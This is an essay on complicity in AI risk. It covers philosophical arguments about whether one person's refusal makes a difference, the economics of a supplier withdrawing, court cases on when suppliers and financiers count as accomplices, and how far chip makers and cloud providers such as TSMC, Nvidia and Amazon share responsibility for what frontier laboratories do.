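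Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job to keep a keener person out, then secretly works as slowly as he can without being fired. Glover doubts that many people could deceive their colleagues every day without becoming dishonest in the rest of their lives or coming to despise themselves.

Some effects of refusal reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. Resignations from a laboratory might work the same way if each made the next one easier, although nobody knows how many it would take to start a spiral. Glover admits that side effects don't always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family to support and no other prospects influences hardly anybody, and the consequences may on balance favour his taking the job.

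### When a supplier withdraws

When a supplier leaves the market, its rivals replace part of its output. Suppose a company making 1 per cent of the world's AI chips stops production. Buyers compete for the remaining chips, which raises the price. The higher price leads rivals to make more chips and buyers to buy fewer. Total output falls, but by less than 1 per cent.

How much less depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which rivals increase their output when the price rises by 1 per cent, and the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. For a small withdrawal, the fraction of the withdrawn output that the market really loses is:

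demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

If both are 1, the price rises by about 0.5 per cent. Rivals then make up half of the missing chips and buyers go without the other half, so the total falls by 50 per cent of what the company withdrew. If the elasticity of supply is only 0.25, the price has to rise by about 0.8 per cent, and even then rivals replace only a fifth of the missing chips. The fall is now 80 per cent. Desperate buyers have the opposite effect, because they would rather pay more than go without:

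| Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Lost to the market for every 100 chips withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 50 |

A supplier is completely replaceable only in extreme cases, where rivals can expand output without any rise in price or customers will buy the same amount at any price. A shareholder who sells her shares is close to this extreme, because someone else must buy them.

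Scarce capacity weakens the defence that someone else would have done it, because rivals cannot expand quickly. A chip factory takes years to build. When every factory is full, higher prices lead to hardly any more chips, so the market loses nearly everything that a supplier withdraws.

This applies only to whoever controls the scarce thing. If factory space is scarce, a chip designer that shuts down frees space for a rival's chips, and the total number of chips made may barely fall. The factory is much harder to replace, and so is the only maker of a machine that every factory needs. Refusing one customer also doesn't reduce production. A designer that turns away a laboratory during a shortage will sell the same chips to the next buyer, which might be a hospital or a more careless laboratory.

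Given enough time, rivals can also build factories. If the elasticity of supply rises from 0.25 to 4 over several years, while the elasticity of demand stays at 1, the fall in total output shrinks from 80 per cent of what the supplier withdrew to 20 per cent. So a supplier that withdraws may mostly cause a delay, which is somewhat useful if people use the time to make AI safer.

### One chance in 25

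No one takes the place of a subscriber who cancels. Her excuse for staying is instead that 20 dollars a month is too little to matter. Glover illustrates this kind of excuse with a story in which a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they want to do it again but feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit tells himself that he has harmed no one, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, each contributor does a fraction of it. If it takes a hundred such acts to make a noticeable difference, each act does a hundredth of that harm.

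Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, won't allow consequentialists to divide up harm like this, because belonging to a group that does harm doesn't prove that one's own act had any effect. He argues from the small chance of a large effect. His example is a shopper who buys a chicken from a butcher. The butcher doesn't react to each sale, but when he has sold 25 chickens he orders another 25 from a factory farm. The shopper does not know how many other people will buy one that day. She has a 1 in 25 chance of being part of a total that triggers an order, and if she is, her purchase affects 25 chickens:

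(1/25) × 25 = 1

On average, then, buying one chicken causes one chicken's suffering, just as if the butcher had ordered it for her. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because if crates are larger, she is less likely to trigger an order, but the order is proportionally bigger. Similarly, if a laboratory expanded its data centre once for every 10,000 extra subscribers, each new subscriber would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering an expansion big enough for 10,000 people.

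Kagan grants that his argument doesn't apply when someone knows that her purchase will make no difference. He imagines a shopper who learns from a reliable source that exactly 66 other chickens will sell that day. Hers would be the 67th, and because 67 is not a multiple of 25, she knows that buying it will change nothing. A consequentialist then has no objection to the purchase unless it has side effects. An engineer who was certain of being replaced by someone equally good would be in the same position, but engineers don't get such reliable information and have to estimate probabilities.

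Critics think Kagan is too optimistic about those probabilities. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, holds that in some cases an individual act has no chance of making a difference, and that in others the chance is so small that it is practically zero. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, also rejects the argument from expected effects. If a laboratory plans its data centres years ahead from rough forecasts, with plenty of spare capacity, the chance that one cancellation alters the plan could be far below 1 in 10,000. Kagan could answer that if subscriptions affect the plan at all, each has some effect on average, and a subscriber has no reason to think hers has less than the average effect. That is a good answer if she knows nothing about the laboratory's planning, but it is weaker if she knows that the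 laboratory has just signed a ten-year lease.

Kagan and Nefsky also disagree about harms that grow by imperceptible steps. Suppose a thousand people each control a switch on a torture machine, and no single switch makes a difference the victim can feel. Kagan argues that this is impossible. If every step felt exactly like the one before, the victim, who says he is not in pain after the first switch, would say the same after every other switch, including the thousandth, when he is in agony. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel. One might reply that "pain" has no sharp boundary, so the victim's answer could change at some point without any change in how he feels. If so, there may be no triggering switch for anyone to have a chance of flipping.

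### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution drops the assumption, shared by Glover and Kagan, that an act can help bring about an outcome only if it might make a difference to it. She thinks voters already reject this assumption without noticing. Many people vote to help their candidate win and never consider that their one vote might decide the result.

*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) uses an example from Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people each have a pint of water that they could pour into a cart. The driver will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man one extra drop, which is too little for him to feel. Yet it seems plain that pouring in a pint could help. Nefsky thinks that some causal contributions are superfluous and do not help. Roughly, her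 test is whether the outcome might still fail to come about partly because too few people act. Another pint therefore helps while the cart might still leave half empty, but not once it is overflowing.

On this account, refusing a job can help to slow a reckless laboratory even if the laboratory fills the post, provided there is a real possibility that enough people will refuse. Each refusal contributes to a possible shortage when engineers are scarce and many have doubts. But if a thousand qualified applicants are waiting and none has doubts, the refusal looks superfluous, and the replaceability defence still holds.

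Nefsky also thinks that Kutz's idea of participation does not explain why a person should bother to pour in her pint of water. Saying that she would be doing her part to relieve the men's thirst assumes that the pint is useful, which is what the person doubts. If the pint only expresses solidarity, she could keep the water and hold up a banner instead. Nefsky is asking how people can prevent future harm, so her criticism need not affect Kutz's claim that the airmen are accountable for Dresden.

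Her account implies a loose duty. She thinks people who want to limit climate change must refrain from driving and flying enough of the time, but no particular journey need be wrong. A subscriber could meet a similar duty by supporting careful laboratories over the years, without having to cancel on any particular day. It is harder to see what "enough of the time" would mean for an engineer with one full-time job.

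In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo doubts that Nefsky's reason can make an act worth doing when the act makes no difference, and thinks her account gives the wrong results in some cases. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks sets a stricter condition than Nefsky does. He thinks people are obliged to contribute only if they can raise the probability of the outcome to an appropriate extent. On his view, it matters again whether an engineer would be replaced, because one whose refusal hardly changes the chance of a slowdown would have no obligation to refuse.

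### What one in fact did

All of this concerns whether withdrawing would do any good, not whether people are responsible for what they did. A thief who takes an unlocked bicycle still has to return it, even if another thief would have taken it. Likewise, parents thank the swimmer who pulls their child out of a river, even if another swimmer was about to jump in.

If people were not responsible for harm that someone else would have done anyway, no one would be responsible whenever several people were willing to do it. Suppose two engineers are equally able and willing to do a reckless job. Whichever of them takes it can truthfully say that the other would have done so, and each one's excuse then depends on the other's readiness to do wrong. A hired killer could make the same excuse if another killer would have taken the contract. A sensible defender of the replaceability argument will therefore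 claim only that there was no point in refusing, not that the person who did the job is not answerable for it.

But it may seem unfair to blame someone for accepting if there was no point in refusing. The killer is still to blame because his victim has a right not to be killed by him, and she does not lose it because other killers are available. This argument is weaker for a chip designer, who injures nobody directly. It is reasonable to think that being replaceable reduces the blame on such remote contributors, as well as the case for their withdrawing, but less reasonable to think so of the engineer who builds the model.

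Glover is wary of people who care too much about what they personally do. He discusses the "Solzhenitsyn principle", from the novelist's Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world, but not through me. In another of Williams's cases, soldiers will shoot twenty captives unless a visitor shoots one of them himself. If he refuses so as to avoid killing anyone himself, more people die. Williams says only that the right answer is not obvious. Glover thinks we can admire a man who cannot bring himself to shoot and still believe he chose wrongly, because judging a person's character is different from judging what he should have done.

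If the other candidate is as zealous as the older chemist says, George might be right to take the job, but his reasons would still matter, as they did for Gardner's arms dealer. If he takes it to keep the other man out, and would resign if a more reluctant chemist could replace him, the threat of replacement is part of his justification. If he would have taken it for the salary anyway, the other man doesn't affect his decision, and George has to answer for whatever weapons he helps to develop.

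## When does the law treat a supplier or financier as an accomplice?

Courts give little weight to the excuse that someone else would have done it. In 1894 the Supreme Court of Alabama considered the conduct of a judge named Tally, whose brothers-in-law had ridden off to kill a man. When a relative of the man sent a telegram to warn him, Tally wired the telegraph operator not to let the man get away. The court held that Tally was an accomplice to the murder even if the man would probably have died anyway, because making the killing easier was enough. On that reasoning, a chip designer could not defend itself by arguing that a rival would have supplied equally good chips.

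An accomplice must give assistance and have a guilty state of mind, and most cases against suppliers and financiers depend on the second requirement. Judges have long disagreed about whether a supplier need only have known what the customer would do or must also have wanted the customer to succeed. The dispute arises both in criminal trials and in civil suits, where victims claim damages from someone who "aided and abetted" a tort.

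### Knowledge or purpose

In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Peoni sold counterfeit notes in the Bronx to a buyer, who resold them. Prosecutors charged Peoni with helping the second buyer to possess them. Peoni must have known that his customer might resell the notes. But Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court in New York, held that an accomplice must take part in a crime as something he wishes to bring about, and "seek by his action to make it succeed". Peoni had no interest in the notes once he had his money, so the court reversed his conviction.

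Another federal appeals court took the opposite view two years later, in *Backun v. United States*. Judge John Parker wrote that a man who sells a gun, knowing that the buyer wants it for a murder, could hardly escape conviction by showing that he charged the full price. English judges reached a similar result in *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959). The Board's weighbridge clerk told a lorry driver that his load of coal was illegally heavy, the driver said he would risk it, and the clerk gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the Board's conviction for assisting the offence, although the Board gained nothing from the extra weight.

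Hand's rule protects ordinary trade. If knowledge were enough for liability, a shopkeeper might have to question every customer with a bad reputation. But the rule also favours a seller who is completely indifferent to the harm, and a victim has no reason to care whether the man who armed her attacker wanted her to die or just didn't mind.

Courts often avoid choosing between a knowledge test and a purpose test by treating knowledge as evidence of purpose. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order company sold a country doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than his patients could have needed. It offered discounts for large orders, and the federal narcotics bureau had warned the company that it was supplying doctors convicted of drug offences. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with the doctor. It reasoned that the quantities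 and sales methods showed more than indifference, and that someone who sells morphine has more reason to ask about its use than someone who sells sugar.

International tribunals have been just as divided. In 1998 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an accomplice must give help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on the crime, and must know that it assists the crime. In 2013 its appeals judges acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who had supplied Bosnian Serb forces, because he had not specifically directed his help towards their crimes. Less than a year later, the same tribunal's appeals judges rejected that requirement. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets a stricter mental test, requiring that an accomplice act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. However, another clause covers people who intentionally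 contribute to a group's crime while knowing what the group intends. Lawyers dispute whether "purpose" requires wanting the crime itself or only intending to give the help.

### The Zyklon B trial

Zyklon B was a prussic acid pesticide that the German authorities used to kill lice in barracks and clothing. The SS also used it to murder about a million people, most of them Jews. Bruno Tesch's Hamburg firm, Tesch & Stabenow, distributed the gas east of the Elbe, including to Auschwitz, but did not make it. The firm also sold fumigation equipment and trained people to use the gas. In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and a technician, Joachim Drosihn, for supplying the gas knowing that the SS was using it to kill prisoners.

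The evidence against Tesch was direct. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read Tesch's report of a business trip. He said it described officers complaining that shooting Jews was unhygienic and proposing to use gas, and Tesch offering to train SS men in the method. A secretary testified that Tesch had told her people were being gassed. Tesch denied knowing this. Nobody had seen Weinbacher receive such information, but he ran the firm for more than half the year while Tesch was travelling, and he had access to the travel reports and sales figures. The court convicted both men, and they were hanged.

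Drosihn inspected and repaired equipment and took no part in selling the gas. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said that knowing how the gas was used could not make Drosihn guilty unless he was in a position to influence or prevent its supply. The court acquitted him without giving written reasons, but the most likely explanation is that he lacked such control. The same reasoning might protect an accountant at an AI laboratory. It would give less protection to an engineer who trains the models, because his work goes into them even if he has no say in their release, whereas Drosihn's work was not part of the sales.

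Other judges were more cautious about inferring knowledge. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted IG Farben directors who sat on the board of the company that controlled sales of Zyklon B. It held that large shipments to concentration camps did not prove that the directors knew of the killings, because the camps also needed the gas for delousing. The following year, another Nuremberg tribunal tried Karl Rasche, a director of Dresdner Bank, which had lent money to SS businesses that used slave labour. The judges found that he knew what the loans were for but acquitted him on that charge, reasoning that a bank sells credit "in the same manner as the merchandiser of any other commodity".

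That comparison is weak because Tesch also sold a commodity, and knowing how it would be used was enough to get him hanged. A better distinction is that the gas itself killed people, while money has many uses. But money is also easier to redirect than gas, so a lender who knows that a borrower relies on slave labour has helped the whole business, including the slavery.

### Selling to everyone on the same terms

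Recent American decisions have mostly favoured suppliers. *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a statute that allows claims against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to certain acts of terrorism. They argued that the companies had known for years that Islamic State used their sites to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' recommendation systems had spread the group's videos. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

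Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the companies had treated Islamic State like any of their billions of other users, and that their recommendation systems matched content to viewers regardless of what the content was. Nobody alleged that the attacker had used the sites to plan the attack. The relatives' underlying complaint was that the companies had failed to remove the group, which they had no legal duty to do. Liability required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. Thomas said the result might differ if a company provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold "such dangerous wares" to a terrorist group that an attack was foreseeable.

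Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) on a suit that Mexico had brought against seven American gun makers. Mexico alleged that they supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, and that they designed some pistols to appeal to drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most suits over the criminal use of guns but has an exception that could cover makers who aid illegal sales. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous court that Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the makers had helped with. The makers mostly sold to independent wholesalers, and many law-abiding customers also liked the pistols. According to SCOTUSblog, she thought the complaint showed "indifference" rather than "assistance".

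The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) is a harder case, because Cox had been told about particular customers. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. In roughly two years, it received 163,148 notices identifying connections used to share music illegally. It cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies a billion dollars. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict, holding that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that its service was tailored to infringement, meaning it had no other substantial use.

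In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), law professor Ochoa writes that the Cox decision seems to reject the older rule, under which knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it was enough for liability. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but two thought the majority's rule was too narrow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the ordinary law of aiding and abetting might still apply in other copyright cases. The Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users do. By the same logic, a cloud company would seldom be liable merely because a customer trained a model on pirated books.

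### Tailoring, and customers who are known to do wrong

A supplier that adapts its product to help a wrongdoer is more likely to count as an accomplice than one that sells a standard product at the usual price. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government persecutes, sued Cisco for helping to build a surveillance system called the Golden Shield. They alleged that Cisco had promised to adapt the system to the campaign against them, that its engineers had designed it to recognise their patterns of internet use, and that officials had then tortured people the system identified. No court has tried these allegations.

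Cisco nevertheless won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Six justices held that only Congress, not the courts, may create new rights to sue for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. Eight agreed that a separate statute on torture does not cover people who only aid torture. The justices did not decide whether Cisco had helped with torture. They also did not decide whether knowledge is enough for liability under the older statute, a question they had declined to consider, as the list of questions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026) shows. Still, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) concludes that the ruling has largely closed American courts to claims that companies aided human rights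 abuses.

In April 2026 a Paris court convicted the cement company Lafarge of financing terrorism and sentenced its former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison. ICTJ's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Jihadists in Syria* (2026) reports that Lafarge paid Islamic State and other armed groups nearly €5.6 million in 2013 and 2014 to keep a cement plant in Syria running. Other multinationals had left the country in 2012, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French cement maker convicted of financing terror groups* (2026), which also reports that Lafont's lawyer said he would appeal.

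French law makes it a crime to finance terrorism knowing what the money is for, so a commercial motive was no defence for Lafarge's managers, even though nobody suggested they wanted terrorist attacks. Justice Rapid Response's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Terrorism in Syria* reports that the defendants claimed not to have known about the armed groups' terrorist activities. Global Cement quotes another convicted executive, Christian Herrault, who asked what would have happened to the plant's employees if the company had left. His question is fair, but paying armed groups to keep the plant open also endangered everyone those groups attacked.

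*Kashef v. BNP Paribas* concerns banking services that the French bank gave to the government of Sudan, which committed atrocities against its own people. In October 2025 a New York jury found the bank liable and awarded three Sudanese plaintiffs almost $21 million (Hon, 2026). The jury had to apply Swiss law, under which an accomplice can be liable if it consciously helped and should have known that it was contributing to a wrong. Hausfeld, which represents the plaintiffs, argues on its page about the case that Sudan needed an international bank to turn its oil into usable money.

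BNP Paribas has appealed the verdict, so it may not stand. The trial judge refused to set it aside in January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Loses Bid to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026) reports. The bank's statement *Sudan Litigation* (2025, since updated) argues that the judge misread Swiss law and excluded evidence that Swiss and European law permitted the transactions.

These cases are easier to compare side by side:

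| Case | What the defendant supplied | What it was shown or alleged to know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesch | Pesticide, with an offer of training | That the SS was gassing people | Convicted and hanged |
| Rasche | Bank loans | That the borrowers used slave labour | Acquitted on that charge |
| *Taamneh* | Websites open to anyone | That terrorists were among the users | Not liable |
| Smith & Wesson | Guns, mostly through wholesalers | That some dealers broke the law | Not liable |
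| Cox | Internet access on standard terms | Which connections infringers used | Not liable |
| Cisco | A surveillance system, allegedly customised | The persecution it would serve | Claim barred |
| Lafarge | Payments to armed groups | Who the groups were | Convicted |
| BNP Paribas | Banking for a government | That government's abuses | Liable, under appeal |

Suppliers usually win when they sell the same thing to everyone on equal terms. Being warned about a customer, as Cox was in 163,148 notices, does surprisingly little by itself to make a supplier liable, even if the supplier keeps serving that customer. Warnings matter more when the seller deals directly with a known wrongdoer, as Lafarge did, or sells something with few innocent uses in the quantities ordered, as Direct Sales did. The outcome also depends on the legal system. Cox might have lost under a rule that knowledge is enough,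 and the claim against Cisco failed for a reason unrelated to Cisco's conduct.

These tests favour a chip designer that sells to any AI laboratory that can pay. A cloud company that designs a data centre around one laboratory's training runs has tailored its service, but only to training, whereas Cisco's accusers alleged that Cisco had tailored its product to persecution. Designing the data centre this way is no more suspicious than other custom work unless training the model is itself wrongful.

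### The UN and OECD standards

Companies are also held to standards that no court enforces directly. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should look for harm to human rights in its own work and its business relationships. How it should respond depends on its connection to the harm. The examples here come from the UN human rights office's guide to the Principles.

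| Connection | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A restaurant routinely discriminates against customers because of their race | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | A retailer changes an order at the last minute, which pushes its supplier into breaking labour standards | Stop contributing, help to provide a remedy, and use its influence to reduce the remaining harm |
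| The harm is directly linked to its products or services | A supplier breaks its contract by giving embroidery work to children | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, but it need not provide the remedy itself |

A company without enough influence should try to gain more, for example by joining with other customers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking account of any harm that leaving would do. So even a supplier that has not contributed to a harm, in the UN's sense, may need to act. A company can also move from one category to another. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised that a bank directly linked to a harm could become a contributor to it if it knew of the problem and kept lending without taking reasonable steps.

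The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has similar Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The 2023 revision extends these checks to the development, financing, sale and use of technology, so they cover chip makers and investors as well as laboratories. Under the Guidelines, a contribution must be substantial, meaning that it causes, facilitates or gives an incentive for the harm. According to the OECD's guidance for institutional investors, even a minority shareholding can link an investor directly to a company's harms. Under the OECD's AI principles, revised in 2024, those who develop and operate AI systems should manage risks throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, cooperate with their suppliers and users. Complaints under the Guidelines go to government offices called National Contact Points, which can mediate and publish findings but cannot award damages.

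These standards suit AI risk better than the courts' tests because they cover harm that has not happened yet. Under them, a company that cannot deal with every danger at once should start with the most severe, and the UN's guide gives severity more weight than likelihood. A chip designer could therefore have a duty to ask a laboratory about its safety tests even if it has not aided any wrong. But the Guiding Principles do not specify how plausible a danger must be before a company has to investigate it, and sceptics dispute whether AI catastrophe is plausible enough. A company can also appear to comply just by sending its customers a questionnaire.

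### No crime yet

An accomplice is liable only if somebody else has committed a wrong. If a laboratory trains a frontier model lawfully, its suppliers cannot be accomplices to a crime, however much they know. Civil claims face a similar obstacle, because people usually cannot recover damages for negligence unless they have been injured. Some American states punish reckless endangerment even when nobody is injured, but a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the danger was real, which would be very difficult because experts disagree about it.

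The law can treat someone as an accomplice to a catastrophe even if it was an accident. *State v. McVay* (1926) arose after a steamer's boiler exploded and killed many passengers. Rhode Island prosecutors charged the captain and the engineer with manslaughter for running a dangerous boiler, and charged a third man, Kelley, with urging them to do it. Rhode Island's Supreme Court held that someone could be an accessory to a death that nobody intended if he had encouraged the grossly negligent act that caused it.

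Civil law can also hold a helper liable for harm she did not plan. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a woman had kept the accounts for her partner's trade in stolen goods. He killed a doctor who surprised him during a burglary, and a federal appeals court held her liable for the death because violence was a foreseeable result of the enterprise she was helping. *Taamneh* treats this decision as the leading guide to civil aiding and abetting. Burglary was already illegal, however, and the closest equivalent for AI would be a law that required safety tests before training. A laboratory that skipped the tests would commit an offence, and a cloud company that knowingly helped it to do so might be an accomplice before anyone was hurt.

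A modest harm such as the breach of Hugging Face does little to make others liable as accomplices. Even if a court found that OpenAI had been negligent, a helper would generally be liable for civil aiding and abetting only if it knew that OpenAI was breaching a duty. A chip designer that had never heard of the tests would not have known that. An engineer who set up the tests carelessly would be at fault for his own carelessness, so the law of complicity would not be needed to hold him responsible.

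A contributor who would win in court may still be morally complicit. Judges limit liability for reasons that do not excuse the contributor's conduct, such as the high standard of proof in criminal trials and the fear that sellers would refuse innocent customers. The majority in *Cisco* acknowledged that such cases often involve "heinous and inhumane acts" but barred the claim because of who has the power to make law. If the allegations are true, Cisco's engineers helped to persecute people, and a ruling on the powers of Congress does not excuse them.

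Some legal reasons do have moral weight, though. Cox could not tell which person in a household or café had shared the music, so cutting off a connection could punish people who had done nothing wrong. A chip designer that refused to sell to a laboratory it thought reckless would not have this problem, because it would know whom it was refusing, even if it could not be sure that the laboratory was reckless.

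## How far do chip makers and cloud providers share responsibility for AI risk?

A frontier laboratory can replace an engineer or do without a subscriber, but it cannot easily replace the companies that supply its computing power. Only a few companies can make chips or rent them out in the quantities a laboratory needs. They know who their largest customers are, and several own part of a laboratory they supply. If anyone outside a laboratory shares much responsibility for what it does, these suppliers are the most likely to.

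### Who the laboratories depend on

TSMC earned about 70 per cent of the world's contract chip-making revenue in mid-2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. It makes nearly all the leading AI accelerators, including Nvidia's and those that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Most estimates put Nvidia's share of accelerator sales that year at 80 to 90 per cent, though they usually left out chips like Google's, which Google mostly rented out instead of selling. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market for rented computing power. According to Synergy Research Group, their shares of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025 were 29, 20 and 13 per cent respectively.

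Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the giant cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56 per cent, of the data-centre revenue. These companies may use the chips themselves or rent them to others, so Nvidia cannot always tell which laboratory will train models on them.

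The laboratories have tried not to depend on any one supplier. OpenAI got almost all its cloud computing from Microsoft until January 2025, but by the end of that year it had also signed contracts with Oracle and Google, and one for $38 billion with Amazon. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Each cloud company and chip designer is therefore easier to replace than one would expect from its market share. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, a supplier's contribution becomes less central when a laboratory has more ways to build the same model without that supplier.

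Nearly all of these options still depend on TSMC. A laboratory that lost Nvidia could turn to Google, but TSMC also makes Google's chips and is much harder to replace. If ASML refused to sell its machines, the effect would be slower, because TSMC could keep printing chips for years with the machines it already owns. ASML therefore has more influence over how fast the supply of chips grows than over any model in training today.

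### Suppliers that own part of their customers

The ties listed here were public by the end of 2025. Later funding rounds have changed some of the percentages. Mistral is a French AI developer.

| Supplier | Laboratory | Stake or commitment |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Mistral | About 11 per cent, for €1.3 billion |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27 per cent after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 |
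| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion |
| Google | Anthropic | About 14 per cent in early 2025, without voting rights |

When Microsoft and Nvidia announced their investments in Anthropic in November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's systems. Some of the invested money would therefore return to the investors as revenue. Critics mostly worry that such deals inflate the suppliers' sales, but the deals also affect the suppliers' complicity. A supplier that invests in a laboratory helps it pay for computing power, which is a larger contribution than only selling it what it can already afford.

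A supplier that invests in a laboratory also has a reason to share the laboratory's goal, because it profits if the laboratory succeeds, while a mere seller wants only its money. That doesn't mean the investor wants the laboratory to go ahead regardless of the danger, which would make its complicity worse. Investing doesn't necessarily give it a say in the laboratory's decisions either. Google's shares in Anthropic, for example, came with no votes.

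Microsoft owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. A supplier in that position sells more computing power if both laboratories keep racing, whichever one wins. A slowdown might make each laboratory safer, but it would cost the supplier money. This incentive doesn't prove anybody's intention, but it makes a supplier's assurances about the pace of AI development less trustworthy than those of someone with nothing to lose from a pause.

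Amazon and Anthropic may have the closest tie. In 2025 Amazon opened Project Rainier, a group of data centres it built mainly for Anthropic, with nearly half a million Amazon-designed AI chips. Anthropic's engineers also advise Amazon on the design of its chips. This joint planning makes Amazon look more like a participant, in Kutz's sense, than a company that only rents out computing power.

### Reasons to hold suppliers responsible

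A company that is one of three or four possible suppliers cannot say that its contribution makes little difference, as a subscriber paying 20 dollars alongside millions of others can. If Amazon closed Project Rainier, Anthropic would need many months to find as much computing power elsewhere, and some of its training would stop in the meantime. Hopkins and colleagues trace the present supply chains to a system that gave a few companies massive computing capacity and much of the control over the industry's direction.

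Suppliers also know a lot about their largest customers. Executives negotiate contracts worth tens of billions of dollars in person, and they know the customer intends to train a frontier model. In *Taamneh*, by contrast, Islamic State's supporters were a few among billions of users. A cloud company may not know how dangerous the model will be, but it has ample opportunity to ask.

Profit is a further reason, because it affects what a supplier can afford. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so the goods it sold cost about a quarter of what customers paid for them. It made a net profit of $65.3 billion in three months. A company that profitable could pay for careful checks on its customers, or lose one of them, without serious harm to itself.

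Nvidia is also helping to plan the growth of AI by ordering far ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and that the latest increase came mainly from multi-year memory contracts. These commitments will make it expensive for Nvidia to slow down later, but the company took them on when the current debate about AI catastrophe was already well under way.

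### Reasons to hold them less responsible

The accelerators used for AI also help meteorologists forecast the weather and chemists look for new drugs, and ASML's machines also print the processors in ordinary phones. Most people would not hold a steel mill responsible for tanks built with its steel. That comparison fits ASML well and TSMC fairly well, but it is much weaker for a cloud company that has reserved a data centre for one laboratory's training.

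Suppliers also have no control over training. Nvidia does not choose the data, set the safety tests or decide when to release a model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft helped to fund, cites Fraser and Suzor's argument that a party can be accountable only if it has both knowledge and control. Cloud companies usually do not know how a developer's model fails, because developers keep that information to themselves for commercial reasons. But a supplier can still refuse to supply a developer, just as a bar owner can refuse to serve a drunk customer who may drive.

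The most serious objection is that governments should decide who may build dangerous technology. Nobody elected Nvidia's directors, and a company that refused to supply laboratories on safety grounds might apply that policy only to rivals of the laboratory it had invested in. Competition law would make it risky for suppliers to agree on a joint refusal. New managers can also drop a private policy. Jensen Huang, who had run Nvidia since its foundation, resigned on 12 November 2026, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the board is still looking for a permanent successor.

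These are good reasons to prefer laws to the judgement of suppliers, but they do not show that suppliers may ignore the danger until laws are passed. A factory owner must keep his machines safe even if no inspector ever comes, and the UN Guiding Principles similarly treat a company's responsibility as separate from the state's. The objection does limit what suppliers owe, because a supplier that decides by itself which laboratories may exist comes close to governing. A supplier can still ask a laboratory for its safety results without taking power away from any parliament.

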